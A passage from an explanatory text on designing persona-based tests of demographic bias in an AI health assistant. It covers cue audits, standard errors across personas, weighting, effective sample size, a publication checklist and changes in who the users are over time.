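Some requests stop making sense when the user's sex is changed. A man would not normally ask about period pain, and a woman's stored memories would not include prostate surgery. In other cases, several details have to change together. If the company changes the name to Emily but leaves "as a father of two", the model receives a contradiction. A doctor also needs to identify the requests for which sex is medically relevant. The company should remove all these cases from the comparison and report how many there were, because the result applies only to the requests that remain.

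The choice of names also affects how representative the personas are. Weeber and colleagues used names for which 90% of the people in a voter register had the relevant attribute. Tonneau and colleagues chose the names most strongly associated with each group. These names give a clear signal, but they aren't a random sample of the group's names, so they may exaggerate how much a typical name reveals. To estimate an average over real users, the company should sample names in proportion to how often they occur among its users, including ambiguous ones such as Jordan. Ambiguous names can't stand in for non-binary users, though, so Weeber and colleagues relabeled their non-binary persona "unisex" in the name tests.

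### Auditing the cues

Tonneau and colleagues make two recommendations. Evaluators should use several cues that real users give, and they should audit each cue before drawing conclusions about a group. The audit covers three things:

- how strongly the cue leads the model to infer the group
- which features of language, structure or emotion come with the cue
- which other social attributes it might convey.

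Suppose the company tests three cues to a user's gender, which are a name stored in memory, a direct statement such as "I'm a woman", and a passing mention of a husband or wife. It can ask the model to guess the user's gender from each cue, in a separate run so that the question doesn't influence the advice. It can also compare the length and reading level of the prompts, and ask people what age or income they associate with each name. Mentioning a husband also reveals that the user is married, and some users who mention one are men, so the company can check in its data how often these users are women.

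The two recommendations are hard to follow together, because the cues that occur in real conversations usually carry the most additional information. Tonneau and colleagues see the purpose of an audit as finding out which parts of a cue might explain the result. They don't expect it to isolate a pure effect of race or gender.

They also recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, instead of a single pooled value. Suppose the assistant recommends a doctor to women 0.5 percentage points less often than to men when a name is the only cue, 3 points less often when users state their gender, and equally often when they mention a spouse. The simple average is about 1.2 points, but it doesn't describe any real population. If 60% of requests include a name, 5% state the user's gender, 10% mention a spouse, and none include more than one of these cues, the average effect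 across all requests is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 points. The company should report this figure alongside the three results, because a user who states her gender faces a difference of 3 points.

### How many personas are enough?

Thousands of answers can still give an imprecise result if they come from a few personas. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, analyzed the same problem in experiments where participants judge faces or words. If researchers treat the participants as a sample but not the faces, they will too often mistake a peculiarity of a few faces for a general effect.

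For J personas with K responses each, the variance of the average is

V_persona / J + V_response / (J × K)

V_persona is the variance between personas' true averages, and V_response is the variance between repeated responses to the same persona. The square root of the expression is the standard error, which measures how much the average typically varies between samples.

Suppose V_persona is 100 and V_response is 900, in squared percentage points. An evaluator who can collect 1,000 responses might use 5 personas with 200 responses each. The variance is 100/5 + 900/1,000 = 20.9, and the standard error is 4.6 points. With 100 personas and 10 responses each, the variance is 100/100 + 900/1,000 = 1.9, and the standard error is 1.4 points. Even with unlimited responses, the standard error for five personas would not fall below about 4.5 points.

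Comparing two versions of the same persona makes the estimate more precise. If both versions contain the same conversation, most of the variation between conversations cancels out, including large salary differences like those Neplenbroek and colleagues found. V_persona then measures only how much the effect of changing the attribute varies between personas.

The formula assumes that the personas are independent and that each comes with its own questions. If every persona asks the same ten questions, those questions are another small sample, and adding personas won't make the questions more typical. Using each person's own symptom question avoids this problem.

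### Weighting the results

A sample can deliberately include too many people from a small group, as long as the analysis corrects for it. Each persona's weight is

weight = real share of its group / sampled share of its group

Suppose people aged 18 to 34 ask 50% of the symptom questions, those aged 35 to 64 ask 40%, and those aged 65 or over ask 10%. The company samples 100 personas from each group, so each group is one-third of the sample. Dividing each group's share of the questions by its share of the sample gives weights of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3. If the assistant recommends a doctor less often to women than to men, by 2, 3 and 10 percentage points in the three groups, the unweighted average gap is 5 points. The weighted average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.2 points.

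Unequal weights reduce precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted personas that would give about the same precision, assuming similar variance in each group:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 300² / (100 × 1.5² + 100 × 1.2² + 100 × 0.3²) = 90,000 / 378, or about 238. The overall average is about as precise as if the company had used 62 fewer personas, but the estimate for older users is much better.

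Weighting can't replace people who are missing. If only 6 of the 300 personas were 65 or over, each would have a weight of 5, and the result for that age group would depend on those six. Weighting by age also doesn't correct for other differences, such as donors being healthier or more comfortable with technology than other users of the same age.

### What to publish

Batzner and colleagues based a six-part checklist on their review of 63 papers. The table shows how the health company might complete it.

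| Part of the checklist | What researchers should explain | Health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The task, the ability under test and the domain | Whether to see a doctor about one's own symptoms |
| Population | The target group, its attributes and the type of persona | Adult US users, with gender varied |
| Data source | Existing data, changes to it and how the personas were made | Three months of logs, rewritten for publication |
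| Ecological validity (in the modern sense) | Representativeness, evidence behind the personas and realism of the interaction | Real mix of symptoms, disclosures and memories |
| Reproducibility | Code, the full set of personas and documentation | Code, rewritten personas and weights |
| Generalizability | Baselines, funding, ethics, limitations and the authors' own backgrounds | A no-cue baseline, and a statement that the company tested its own product |

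Of the 63 papers, 44 linked to a code repository, but some repositories contained only a few example personas or incomplete scripts. Batzner and colleagues recommend publishing the full dataset to make results reproducible. A company with medical records can't do this, so it should publish the rewritten personas and report whether they give the same result as the originals.

The checklist mainly improves documentation. A study with five personas and one very strong cue could complete every item, so researchers should also report the number of independent personas, the cue audit and the standard error.

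### Costs, rare groups and changing users

Collecting conversations from people costs more than running the test. With 300 personas, three cues, two versions and ten responses each, the health company's test needs 18,000 responses. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £15,750 before other expenses. The health company already has conversations, but it has to pay doctors to review them and staff to protect its users' privacy.

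Rare groups need their own sample. If one user in 200 has a particular illness, a random sample of 1,000 users will include about five of them, too few for a precise estimate. The company could sample 95 more users with the illness and give each of the 100 a weight of about 0.055 in the overall average, where the mean weight across all users is 1. If it can't find that many, it can work with patients and doctors to write additional cases and report these separately.

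A representative set also goes out of date. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks between April and September 2024. Individual users changed little, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently. This suggests a company could keep its existing personas, add new ones based on recent users, and recalculate the weights.

However, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that individual habits can also change. Over about three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed thoughts or feelings rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in all four countries, and it rose within individual users too. Old conversations may therefore misrepresent even the people who wrote them.

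The company can keep one set of personas fixed and draw another from recent users every few months. If the result changes on the fixed set, the assistant has changed. If it changes only on the recent set, the likely cause is a change in who the users are or what they ask.
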